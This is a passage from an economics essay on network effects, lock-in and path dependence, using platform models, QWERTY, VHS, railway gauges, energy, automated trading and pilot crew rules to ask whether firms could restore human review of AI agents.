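Even a sponsor with a better product may fail if customers expect everyone else to stay where they are. Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel (2013), in *Dynamic Competition with Network Externalities*, model two platforms that compete for identical customers in each period. A customer who joins a platform gets

*q* + β*n* − *p*,

where *q* is the platform's quality, *n* the share of customers who join it, β the strength of the network effect and *p* the price. The platform that won the previous period is "focal": customers join it whenever each would want to if the others did. As an example of what expectations can do, Halaburda and colleagues mention two BlackBerry phones that received glowing reviews but sold slowly, partly because developers doubted that the phones would attract users and wrote few apps for them.

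Let β be 10 and let the rival's quality exceed the incumbent's by *g*. If the platforms compete only once, the incumbent wins unless *g* is more than 10, because a customer who leaves alone gives up network benefits of 10. A second period helps the better platform. In that final period the incumbent could earn 10 − *g* if it were still focal, while the rival could earn 10 + *g* if it had taken over. If they value future profits as much as present ones, each will accept a first-period loss of up to that amount. The incumbent then survives only if

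10 + (10 − *g*) ≥ *g* + (10 + *g*),

so a quality advantage of just over 3.3 is enough to displace it. With three periods, an advantage of about 1.4 is enough.

With no final period, the better platform still wins if owners care moderately about the future. If owners care a great deal, Halaburda and colleagues find several equilibria, and in some a worse incumbent keeps the market indefinitely. The incumbent always fights for its position, so the rival expects a fight and will not sacrifice profits to challenge it. When quality varies at random, the platform with the better average may win even in periods when it is the worse of the two. The earlier models reviewed in the paper give different results on whether far-sighted owners help the better platform, partly because their assumptions about how customers coordinate differ.

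Halaburda and colleagues also replace the network effects with switching costs and let platforms charge new customers a different price. If the players care enough about the future, the better platform then always wins, because no customer has to guess what the others will do. A vendor of human-reviewed agents could use a discount to attract a firm deterred only by the cost of retraining and new software. The vendor would find it harder to attract a firm whose suppliers expect instant answers, because a discount to one buyer does not change how suppliers treat the others.

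### Converters

Expectations matter less if a firm can change its design and still deal with firms that have not changed theirs. Converters make this possible and can reopen a choice that seemed settled. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Thomas Edison's direct current competed with alternating current to supply electricity. *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* describes alternating current as less safe but more efficient over long distances, because the wires it needed were relatively cheap. The rotary converter, which an inventor named Bradley patented in 1887, could turn either current into the other.

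Berg's *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry* (1988) summarises an analysis of this converter by Paul David and Julie Bunn. The converter worked in both directions, but it led the industry to adopt alternating current for generation and transmission. A utility could generate alternating current far from a city, transmit it cheaply, and convert it near customers who already had direct-current equipment, so those customers could keep their equipment. Converting in the other direction offered no comparable saving. According to the Edison Papers, a research project at Rutgers University, the result is today's American grid, in which long alternating-current lines carry power from large, distant stations.

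A converter between agent designs could work similarly. In the 200-firm illustration, an assurance-first firm could restore review on its own if a converter preserved more than 60% of its network gains, since 9 + 0.6 × 20 = 21. But a converter helps whichever design firms would prefer if compatibility didn't matter. If most would prefer low-oversight agents, it would help those agents spread among firms that still use review.

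Berg notes that converters can also weaken the incentive to agree on one standard. Suppose 100 firms have restored review, while another 100 each value working without it at 1. Each partner on the same design is worth 0.1 to a firm, and a converter preserves 92.5% of that value for partners on the other design. Each firm still loses 0.75 to incompatibility, which adds up to 150 across the market. The unreviewed firms would give up only 100 by restoring review, so the market would gain 50. Without the converter, they would restore review once reviewed firms outnumbered them by more than 10. With it, the difference would have to exceed 133. A converter could entrench unreviewed agents more directly by automatically producing the approval records that some partners demand, because the agents could then trade with those partners without any human review.

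Markets may also fail to supply useful converters. *The Provision of (Two‐way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1997) finds that the wrong group may provide them, or they may arrive too late because providers ignore the benefit to users of the rival technology. Farrell and Saloner find that a technology's sole supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly. A dominant vendor of low-oversight agents might therefore choose not to support provisional orders, even if doing so were technically simple.

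### Delegating to AI or verifying its output

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's model to people who use AI. Some accept its output by default, which Hila calls instrumental delegation, while others check all of it or only the parts where errors would be costly. Hila mostly discusses chatbots, but checking output before using it is similar to reviewing an agent's work before it takes effect. The payoff from a path *A*, here delegation, is

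*U*ₐ(*n*ₐ) = *P*ₐ(*n*ₐ)/*C*ₐ + *rn*ₐ, with ∂*P*ₐ/∂*n*ₐ < 0.

*P*ₐ is the quality of the outcome, *C*ₐ the effort it takes, *n*ₐ the number of people on the path and *r* each person's gain from another person taking the same path. In Arthur's payoff, only the last term changes with adoption. In Hila's, quality falls as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people become worse at judging results. Hila also writes that quality may rise at first and fall only beyond a critical level of adoption, which contradicts the formula's condition that quality always falls as adoption grows.

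Returns to delegation still increase if *r* is larger than the quality lost per new user divided by the effort of delegating, *C*ₐ. If *r* is 0.1 and each new user reduces quality by 0.04, the payoff rises by 0.06 per user when *C*ₐ is 1. When *C*ₐ is 0.25, the same loss of quality lowers the payoff four times as much, so the payoff falls by 0.06 per user.

Hila argues that people can remain locked in while their payoffs fall. This is possible if anyone who left on their own would be worse off than if they stayed, but the formula does not give the payoff to someone who leaves and verifies the agents' work. If other people's errors still reach that person, for example through shared documents, leaving does not protect them from those errors. If the errors do not reach them, verification becomes relatively more attractive as quality declines, and people may start to leave.

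Hila also describes two games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by delegating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both verified. In the second, a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other's choice of high standards (disclosing the use of AI and recording where material came from) or low ones. The tables show the payoff to the player choosing the row. Hila gives only symbols and their order, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* in the first game and *A* > *B*, *A* > *D* and *B* > *C* in the second, so the numbers in the tables are illustrative values that fit this order.

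| Prisoner's dilemma | Other verifies | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| Delegate | *T* = 4 | *P* = 1 |

| Coordination game | Other has high standards | Other has low standards |
|---|---|---|
| High standards | *A* = 4 | *C* = 0 |
| Low standards | *D* = 3 | *B* = 2 |

Hila expects one of three equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour). In **delegation lock-in**, people who would rather verify stop once most others delegate, because verifying then puts them at a disadvantage. This equilibrium may not last if undetected errors multiply and nobody can tell good work from bad. In **stratified assurance**, a lasting minority continues to verify, either because its members value understanding and reliability or because they have accepted obligations after discussion with colleagues. In **high-integrity provenance**, institutions change the payoffs through disclosure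 rules, audits and penalties, although some people still evade them.

These outcomes are plausible, but Hila argues for them in words rather than deriving them from the two games. Neither game by itself produces a stable mixture like stratified assurance. That requires players with different payoffs, like the pharmacies that would lose their licences if they stopped reviewing. Hila also does not estimate any payoffs from data, so the model cannot show which equilibrium is likely.

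### Where history matters

Hila presents delegation lock-in as a prisoner's dilemma, but history doesn't affect the outcome of that game. Let *x* be the share of people who verify, and suppose that each person meets others at random. The average payoff is 3*x* for verifying and 4*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 3*x*, for delegating. Delegating is always better by 1, even if 99% of people verify. People therefore end up delegating from any starting point, and explaining this requires neither early accidents nor an installed base.

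In the coordination game, the average payoff is 4*x* for high standards and 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + *x*, for low standards, where *x* is now the share of people with high standards. High standards are better only if *x* is above two-thirds. A group that starts at 70% will move towards high standards, and one that starts at 60% will move towards low standards, although the people and payoffs are the same. The outcome is therefore path-dependent, and the two-thirds threshold plays the role of Arthur's barriers.

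Both the coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma can meet the bare definition of lock-in, but only in the coordination game would earlier adoption cause the lock-in, by encouraging further adoption. Hila describes people who stop verifying once the majority delegates. This fits the coordination game better, since in the prisoner's dilemma they would stop even if everyone else kept verifying.

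The games differ in what a firm would do if all its partners used human review. In the 200-firm illustration, a speed-first firm that went back to unreviewed agents alone would see its payoff fall from 28 to about 5, so it would keep review. Suppose instead that review costs each of the 200 firms 4, and that every unreviewed firm costs each of the others 0.05, perhaps by filling shared supplier records with errors. A firm then saves 4 by dropping review whatever the others do, but if all drop it, each is about 6 worse off than if all had kept it. Firms would drop review on the first day if they could, even with no history of adoption.

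History can matter again if the same firms meet repeatedly. With the payoffs in the table, a firm that stops verifying gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later dealing if its partner responds by stopping too. Two firms that expect to keep trading may therefore both continue to verify, while another pair with the same payoffs settles into mutual delegation. But the threat of losing a partner's verification only works if firms can tell whether their partners verified, and they may be unable to distinguish an order that a person has checked from an unchecked one.

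### An agreed date or lasting enforcement

Firms in a coordination game may need only a shared date to switch together. If all 200 firms in the original illustration expected the others to restore review on 1 January, each would want to do so, and none would want to drop it again the next day. Farrell and Klemperer note that institutions such as consensus standard-setting can help firms coordinate. Not every firm has to switch at first, because the rest would follow once about 60 assurance-first firms had switched, as in the subsidy example.

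A government can help by naming a date or a standard without making it compulsory. Berg's example is stereo television in the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission protected the system that the industry preferred but allowed others to develop. Berg considers the case for mandatory standards weakest for technologies that, like AI agents, have many uses and are changing rapidly, but thinks an official focal point can still be useful when users have no clear favourite.

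An agreed date would not solve a prisoner's dilemma. In the example of shared supplier records, every firm would save 4 by dropping review again on 2 January, whatever it had promised. A regulator that caught one offender in ten would need a penalty of more than 40 to deter firms, and would have to keep inspecting for as long as review was costly. A liability rule could instead make each firm pay for the errors it passed on. Dropping review would then save 4 and cost about 10, but courts would have to trace the errors and enforce the rule indefinitely.

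The argument for acting early also depends on the game. Delay can make intervention much more expensive in a coordination game, as it did for subsidies in Arthur's model. In a prisoner's dilemma, delay allows more harm, but a penalty of 40 would work as well after ten years as on the first day.

Hila expects real situations to combine the two problems. When suppliers accept only instant orders, buyers who want review face a coordination problem, which an agreed date for introducing longer quotation periods could solve. If unreviewed orders also harm outsiders, some buyers would still skip review after the change, and preventing that would require continued enforcement.

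## Historical cases: keyboards, video recorders, railways and energy

Economists decide which technology is better when they build a model, but in a historical case they have to find out whether the losing technology really was better, what kept the winner in use, and what switching would have required. They have argued longest about the typewriter keyboard.

### How QWERTY became the standard

David begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In Sholes's machine a metal arm, or typebar, printed each letter, and the typebars tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. Remington, an arms maker, took over production in 1873 and settled the order of keys now known as QWERTY. The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. The United States probably had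 no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s.

By then, other inventors had found ways to avoid the jams, for example by putting the type on a revolving cylinder. Two successful typewriters, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used a keyboard called the Ideal. The ten letters in its main row are enough to write over 70% of English words.

David thinks touch typing decided the contest. Until the late 1880s typists used four fingers and looked for each key. Touch typing relied on memory instead, and its inventors developed it on Remington's keyboard. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that most offices owned. Few employers would pay to teach a different one, since a typist could take the skill to another job. But manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers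 of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. QWERTY became universal while the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

### Was a better keyboard shut out?

The best-known alternative to QWERTY is the keyboard that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to it repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work. If that was right, employers had ignored a large gain for forty years.

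Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to Puffert, they showed that the claims of a dramatic advantage for the Dvorak keyboard came from dubious experiments, and that the studies they trusted more implied retraining would never recover its cost. The ergonomic research they cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimated it at about 10%.

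These differences matter to an employer. Suppose a typist loses 20 days' work to retraining. A 5% gain in speed would make up the loss after 400 working days and a 10% gain after 200, provided the typist stayed that long. To make it up in ten days, the typist would have to become three times as fast.

Someone learning to type for the first time needs no retraining, but would still choose QWERTY because almost every keyboard uses it. QWERTY therefore seems to be a mild case of lock-in through other people's choices. By the mid-1980s the Apple IIc computer had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak's layout, which made it a nearly free converter. David doubted at the time that people would use it much.

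Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) objected to the "juicy version" of path dependence, in which the past locks people into choices that no longer suit them, because it implies that markets cannot be trusted. The economist Deirdre McCloskey asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this reasoning circular because it assumes that markets correct their mistakes. He argued that where users benefit from each other's choices, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the best technology wins, so people who believe it did should have to prove it. A proper test would cover the manual typewriters that people used for decades as well as today's keyboards. David added that QWERTY was only ever meant as an illustration.

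David is right that a technology's survival does not prove its efficiency. But McCloskey's insurance company is a better test than David allows. It owns its keyboards and could retrain its typists without waiting for any other firm, so its failure to do so suggests that the gain was small or that typists left before the company could benefit. In his 1985 article, David had also called QWERTY "the wrong system" and repeated the Navy's figure, which gave critics good reason to check both claims. The loss still has not been measured, and shifting the burden of proof does not change that.

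Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, examined how well QWERTY suited the machine it was made for. Kay worked out which letters had neighbouring typebars on an 1896 Remington, since these were the most likely to jam, and counted how often those letters appear next to each other in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*.

| Keyboard layout | Risky letter pairs in the novel | Average distance between them |
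|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

On that machine, Dvorak's layout would have risked a jam about 32 times as often as QWERTY. Kay concludes that Sholes came close to the best solution available and that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit, not by accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that intellectual-property strategy also shaped the layout.

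Kay's counts weaken the idea that a poor design won by luck, but they do not explain why QWERTY spread to machines that had no typebars to jam. David's account of trained typists still explains that. Firms could likewise adopt unreviewed AI agents for a good reason that later disappears. For example, they might drop review because checking an order takes ten minutes. If better software later cuts the check to one minute, their suppliers may still expect instant answers.

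### Betamax and VHS

Liebowitz and Margolis's other counterexample is the home video recorder. Arthur had suggested that the VHS format beat Sony's Betamax because small early gains reinforced themselves, and that the better format may have lost. Liebowitz and Margolis found little sign that Betamax was better. *Consumer Reports* rated the VHS picture better in two comparisons and the Betamax picture better in one, and found no difference in a fourth. VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape. The VHS machines that RCA began selling in the United States in 1977 could record for four hours, enough for a football game, while Betamax machines could record for two.

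Betamax also had a head start of about two years, but this did not protect a product with a fault that customers could see. VHS outsold it within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

Increasing returns still played a part. Puffert describes research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it. Video rental later drove Betamax out of the market, but VHS was already well ahead when rental shops became important. This feedback helped a product that many buyers preferred anyway. Buyers could judge recording time in the shop, but a firm may need years to learn how often its unreviewed agents make a serious mistake.

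### Railways that could not share trains

Railway gauge, the distance between the inside faces of the two rails, is a clearer case of lock-in. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, describes how six gauges came into wide use. American engineers visited the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in England, whose gauge was 4 feet 8.5 inches. Many copied that gauge exactly. Others concluded only that the gauge should be about five feet, and built to 4 feet 9 inches, 4 feet 10 inches or 5 feet. The promoters of one Ohio line bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and built their track to fit it. Its gauge of 4 feet 10 inches became the standard for most of the state.

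The first railway in a region usually followed its engineer's preference, and later ones nearly always matched their neighbours. Puffert adapted Arthur's model so that each railway's choice depends on the gauge of nearby lines and not on the total number of users. In computer simulations, most regions settled on a single gauge while the continent as a whole did not. The same happened in North America, which had nine gauge regions by the 1860s. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only 17 or 18% of the continent's routes without meeting a different gauge.

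Farmers can become locked in locally too. Puffert's survey of path dependence cites the economists Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby on farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects but can't because pesticide drifts in from neighbouring fields. All the farms in an area have to change together. Lock-in to AI agents might also be local, since a firm deals mainly with its own suppliers and customers. Freight companies could become locked in to unreviewed agents while hospital pharmacies kept human review. An industry that wanted to restore review would need to persuade only its own trading partners.

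Differences in track gauge were expensive. Gross (2019) reports in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that in the 1850s freight lost a full day at each change of gauge while workers moved it from one train to another. By the 1870s workers could lift a car with a steam hoist and exchange its wheels. This method required yards full of spare wheel sets, and the mismatched cars ran slowly, damaged the track and sometimes risked tipping over on curves.

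Changing the track was often simple. Workers pulled up the spikes, pushed one rail across and hammered in new spikes. In the American South, which used a 5-foot gauge, Puffert puts the cost of converting track and trains at about $150 a mile. But a railway in the interior that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, and one on the region's border would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its line to the other. Most southern lines were therefore locked in to the 5-foot gauge.

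David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, argues that only an outside force can end lock-in. Trade was that force for North America's railways. Incompatible track became more costly as more grain travelled east by rail, and railways dealt with it in several ways. Two American companies paid much of the cost when a Canadian railway laid a third rail, which allowed trains of both gauges to use its line. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines that used other gauges and converted them itself. The Erie Railroad also added a third rail, so the companies that ran its branch lines could convert when it suited them and wear out their old locomotives first.

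### The conversion of the South in 1886

Between 1881 and 1885, a few southern railways with a lot of northern traffic changed to the standard gauge. This put their competitors at a disadvantage, and by 1885 several more were considering the change.

Most of the region's large railways belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that fixed freight prices. At its convention in July 1885, its members decided to change their gauge the following year, and in February 1886 they settled the details. Trains stopped on the evening of 30 May. Over the next 36 hours, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track, and traffic resumed on 1 June. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to pass freely. Work on the locomotives and cars went on for several months before and after the track was moved.

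Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million at the time, or about $31 million in 2019 money. One railway spent about 1.6 times what the breaks in gauge directly cost it each year, so it could expect to recover the money in about 19 months.

Gross also used the cartel's records to see who benefited. On the shortest routes between northern ports and southern cities, about 500 miles, rail freight rose by around 50% and steamship freight fell by around 30%. The effect faded at about 700 miles. Total freight did not measurably increase, and the cartel did not lower its prices. Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion easier by giving the railways a place to organise it and a way to recover their costs, but did not pass the savings on to customers.

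The example gives hope that firms could restore human review in the same way, because thousands of miles of incompatible equipment did not prevent a quick change once the owners agreed on a date. But the southern railways had the unusual advantage of an existing organisation with staff, inspectors and the power to punish members. Firms that use AI agents may have no such organisation, and competition authorities might object if they built one. Gross notes that regulators already watch standard-setting bodies for signs of price-fixing.

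The railways were also joining a larger network that already worked, whereas firms that restored human review would be leaving one unless nearly all the others did the same. Those firms would also have to train new approvers, while a rail is useful as soon as it is in the right place.

Puffert judges that the losses from incompatible gauges in North America were fairly small, and blames them mainly on early builders who did not foresee a national network. Once the losses became obvious, railways found it profitable to remove them, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. Removing incompatible gauges was harder in other countries. Puffert's survey reports that Australia and Argentina each still had three regional gauges, and that Spain had kept its own because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

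Britain was slow to replace its small coal wagons because the people who would have had to pay for the change were not the ones who would have benefited. Collieries and other traders owned many of the wagons, and the law required railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate their owners. The historian Scott calculated that larger, modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. The railways' own return was too low to justify the change, partly because they would save little until most of the old wagons had gone. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from this. Britain replaced the wagons only after it nationalised the railways and the mines in the 1940s. Puffert thinks this may be a rare example of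 inefficiency that people could have remedied, though nobody has worked out whether the gains would have covered the cost of changing the law earlier.

### Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels

The harm from a poor keyboard or railway standard fell mostly on the people who used it or paid for services that relied on it. Energy technologies can also harm people who had no part in choosing them.

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. As Puffert recounts, Cowan argued in 1990 that this design owed its lead to the Cold War. Engineers had developed it for submarines, and the United States hurried it into civilian use because demonstrating peaceful nuclear power quickly mattered more politically than finding the most efficient reactor. Experience with the first plants then made light water the sensible choice for later ones. Cowan gave scientific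 and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much.

Nobody can check whether other reactor designs would have been better than light-water reactors if they had received as much development work, because they never did. Liebowitz and Margolis object to a similar claim, that electric cars might have been better than petrol cars if engineers had worked on them for as long. They say such a claim depends on knowing what people would have learned from investments they did not make. The same objection applies to anyone who says that light-water reactors were the best choice.

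In a later model of Cowan's, each trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about how good it is. Buyers who always choose whichever technology looks best today may therefore abandon a better one after too few trials. The same could happen to AI agents that work with human review. If most firms give them up early, vendors will have little reason to make approval faster or easier, and the remaining reviewed agents will look worse than they might have.

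Gregory Unruh applied the idea of lock-in to whole energy systems in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000). He argued that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them had developed together and now supported each other. Larger power stations made electricity cheaper, lower prices encouraged people to use more, and regulators approved more power stations to meet the demand. Universities trained engineers for the industry, and companies and workers who depended on it had reason to defend it politically.

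Unruh argues that institutions made alternatives to fossil fuels harder to adopt than their costs alone would suggest. Laws and professional habits could likewise make it harder to adopt alternatives to unreviewed agents, for example if insurers set premiums, and courts judged reasonable care, by what most firms do. Much of the damage from climate change falls on people in other countries and later generations, but this is not in itself evidence of lock-in, and the same is true of harm from AI agents.

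The later fall in the cost of solar power shows that an alternative can enter such a system without general agreement to leave it. Germany, Japan and other countries subsidised solar panels while they were expensive. Manufacturers became more efficient as they made more panels, and prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Solar power is now among the cheapest sources of new electricity in much of the world.

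Inverters helped solar power by turning the direct current from panels into the alternating current that the grid carries. Households could keep their wiring and appliances, and buyers did not have to wait for anyone else to switch. Human review could return in a similar way if it became cheap and could be done within the deadlines that suppliers already set. Governments might speed this up by paying for better review tools or by requiring review in a few industries, which would give vendors a market in which to improve the tools.

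But escaping lock-in this way is slow. Solar power needed decades of public support, far more than the small early subsidy that changes the outcome in Arthur's model. Fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, and the carbon dioxide they have already released will keep warming the planet.

### Famous cases and slow technologies

These cases became famous because their outcomes seemed surprising, so they are not a random sample. David wrote in 1985 that the QWERTY story could not establish how much of the world works this way. To find out how common lock-in is, researchers would also need to count technologies that users abandoned without difficulty and those for which manufacturers agreed on a standard in advance, as they did for compact discs and DVDs.

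The cases also differ in how good the evidence about the alternative is. It is best for the southern railways, because neighbouring railways already used the standard gauge and the southern ones later converted to it. It is weaker for keyboards, where the experiments disagree, and weakest for reactors. It will be easier to compare AI agents with and without human review later if some firms keep the review while others do the same work without it. This fits David's advice for technologies with strong positive feedback, which is to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers would like and gather information in the meantime.

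All of these technologies changed much more slowly than AI. David warned in 1999 that keyboards and railway gauges had settled unusually early, and that most systems face more frequent disruption. New AI models appear every few months, and one that made human review much easier or much less necessary could end a lock-in that would have lasted decades on the railways. Rapid change also gives firms less time to discover a problem before most of them have adopted the same design. Supply contracts, insurance rules and staff skills would then help keep firms on that design, and these will not change as fast as the models.

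## Industries that removed a human step before AI agents

Share trading, airline cockpits and driverless cars are closer to the case of AI agents than typing and railways are, because adopting a standard keyboard or track gauge did not take a person's judgement out of the work. In each of the three industries, firms removed a person and then rebuilt equipment, rules and staffing on the assumption that the person would be absent. This absence later caused concern in all three. In a few cases the person came back, but more often machines took over the job.

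### Trading too fast for approval

As late as the early 2000s, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled most trading in the companies listed there. Computers made trading cheaper, and competition between computers made it too fast for anyone to approve individual orders. A firm that offers to buy or sell shares must change its offer when the market moves, or faster rivals will trade with it at the old price. If a person took five seconds to approve an order, the prices it was based on would be out of date. Software also splits large orders into many small ones, so there are far more to approve. To reconstruct a single day of trading, 6 May 2010, regulators examined the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

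US rules also came to favour speed. Regulation NMS, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2005, generally stops an exchange from completing a trade at a worse price than another exchange is offering. The rule protects only offers that a computer can accept immediately, so other exchanges may ignore an offer that waits for a person. An exchange that kept people involved could therefore lose business to automated ones. This advantage was a design-specific return, because only trading without human approval gained from it.

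On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports. A joint investigation by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' computers began passing contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. The same investor had previously taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price.

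Misunderstood Finance's *SEC-CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) reprints the investigators' conclusion that automated execution of a large sell order can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores prices. One person could have reduced the danger by questioning the program's settings before it started, without having to approve thousands of separate orders.

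### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) says that a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that switched on this old function, which no longer registered when an order was complete.

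On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and filled them again and again. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff did not usually read emails of that kind. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool did not show the limits that applied and could not stop an order. Technicians trying to fix the fault made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

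Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. At the average rate the positions grew that morning, an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect within about a second. Having a person approve the 212 customer orders would not have helped, because the orders were correct. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident.

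### Limits and pauses instead of approval

By the time of Knight's loss, the SEC already required automatic limits. Its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with erroneous prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule. The rule makes people responsible for designing and checking the controls, which software then applies to orders.

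Since 2013 exchanges have also used price bands, rejecting trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band for large companies is usually 5% either side of that average. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020.

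The pauses had to cover every exchange. On 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange had its own way to slow trading in a falling share so that people on its floor could find buyers, but other exchanges could keep trading the same share, and many orders went to them. One exchange could not bring back human judgement on its own, just as no firm in the 200-firm illustration could restore review alone. Under a common pause, no exchange can attract orders by continuing to trade, and traders have a few minutes to check what their programs are doing and cancel orders.

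Human approval of individual orders never returned, and it probably should not have. People still ran the trading floor on 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6%. An approver might have stopped some harmful trades, but no approver could have kept up with the market.

### The flight engineer

Airliners of the 1950s and 1960s, such as the Boeing 707, usually carried a flight engineer, who sat at a panel behind the two pilots and managed the fuel, electricity and cabin pressure. By about 1980, computers could run most of these systems and show the pilots any fault on a screen. Manufacturers could leave out the panel, and airlines could save the engineer's salary.

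American pilots' unions objected that two pilots would have too much to do. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of airliners safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. Boeing, which had built its first 767s with a flight engineer's station, then converted most of them to two-pilot cockpits. Ansett Australia was the only airline to fly the 767 with a flight engineer. By the end of the 1980s even the new version of the much larger 747 had a two-pilot cockpit.

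Flight engineers did not return to new airliners. An airline that wanted one today would need an expensive new cockpit, but it would have little reason to want one, because removing the position caused no obvious harm. Flying has become much safer since 1981, though engines, navigation and training all improved over the same period, so the safety record does not prove that a third person in the cockpit would add nothing.

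### Keeping the second pilot

Removing one of the two remaining pilots has proved harder. EU rules require two pilots at the controls of all commercial jets, and of other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Airbus and Dassault Aviation have argued for an exception during cruise flight, so that one pilot could fly while the other slept in a proper rest area. Supporters hope this would ease a pilot shortage, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*.

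A research project for EASA found that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot fly while the other rests would be as safe as having two at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy, and would have no colleague to cross-check decisions. The resting pilot might be groggy if called back suddenly. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews, and has moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). ALPA, the US pilots' union, which has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that pressure for smaller crews continues.

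EASA kept the second pilot because proponents of flying with one pilot at the controls could not show that it was equally safe. EASA has not shown that it would be more dangerous. By requiring proof of equal safety, a safety authority can keep a human role even when every airline would save money by dropping it.

### A second pilot restored after 40 years

In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) brought back the second pilot on some models of the Cessna Citation, a small business jet. These models require two pilots, but since 1984 the FAA had issued exemptions that let suitably trained pilots fly them alone. When it granted the first exemption, no data specifically showed that flying with one pilot reduced safety. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives the reasons for ending the practice. A review that began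 in 2024 found incomplete training records and falsified checks, and the FAA withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers in one category. The FAA also found that these aircraft, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of Citation models designed for one pilot.

That comparison is weak evidence for the value of a second pilot because it involves different aircraft models, and its per-aircraft rate does not account for how much each aircraft flew. A better test would compare the same model flown by one pilot and by two. But the law requires any exemption to have no adverse effect on safety or provide an equivalent level of safety, and the FAA decided that the data undermined the case for this exemption.

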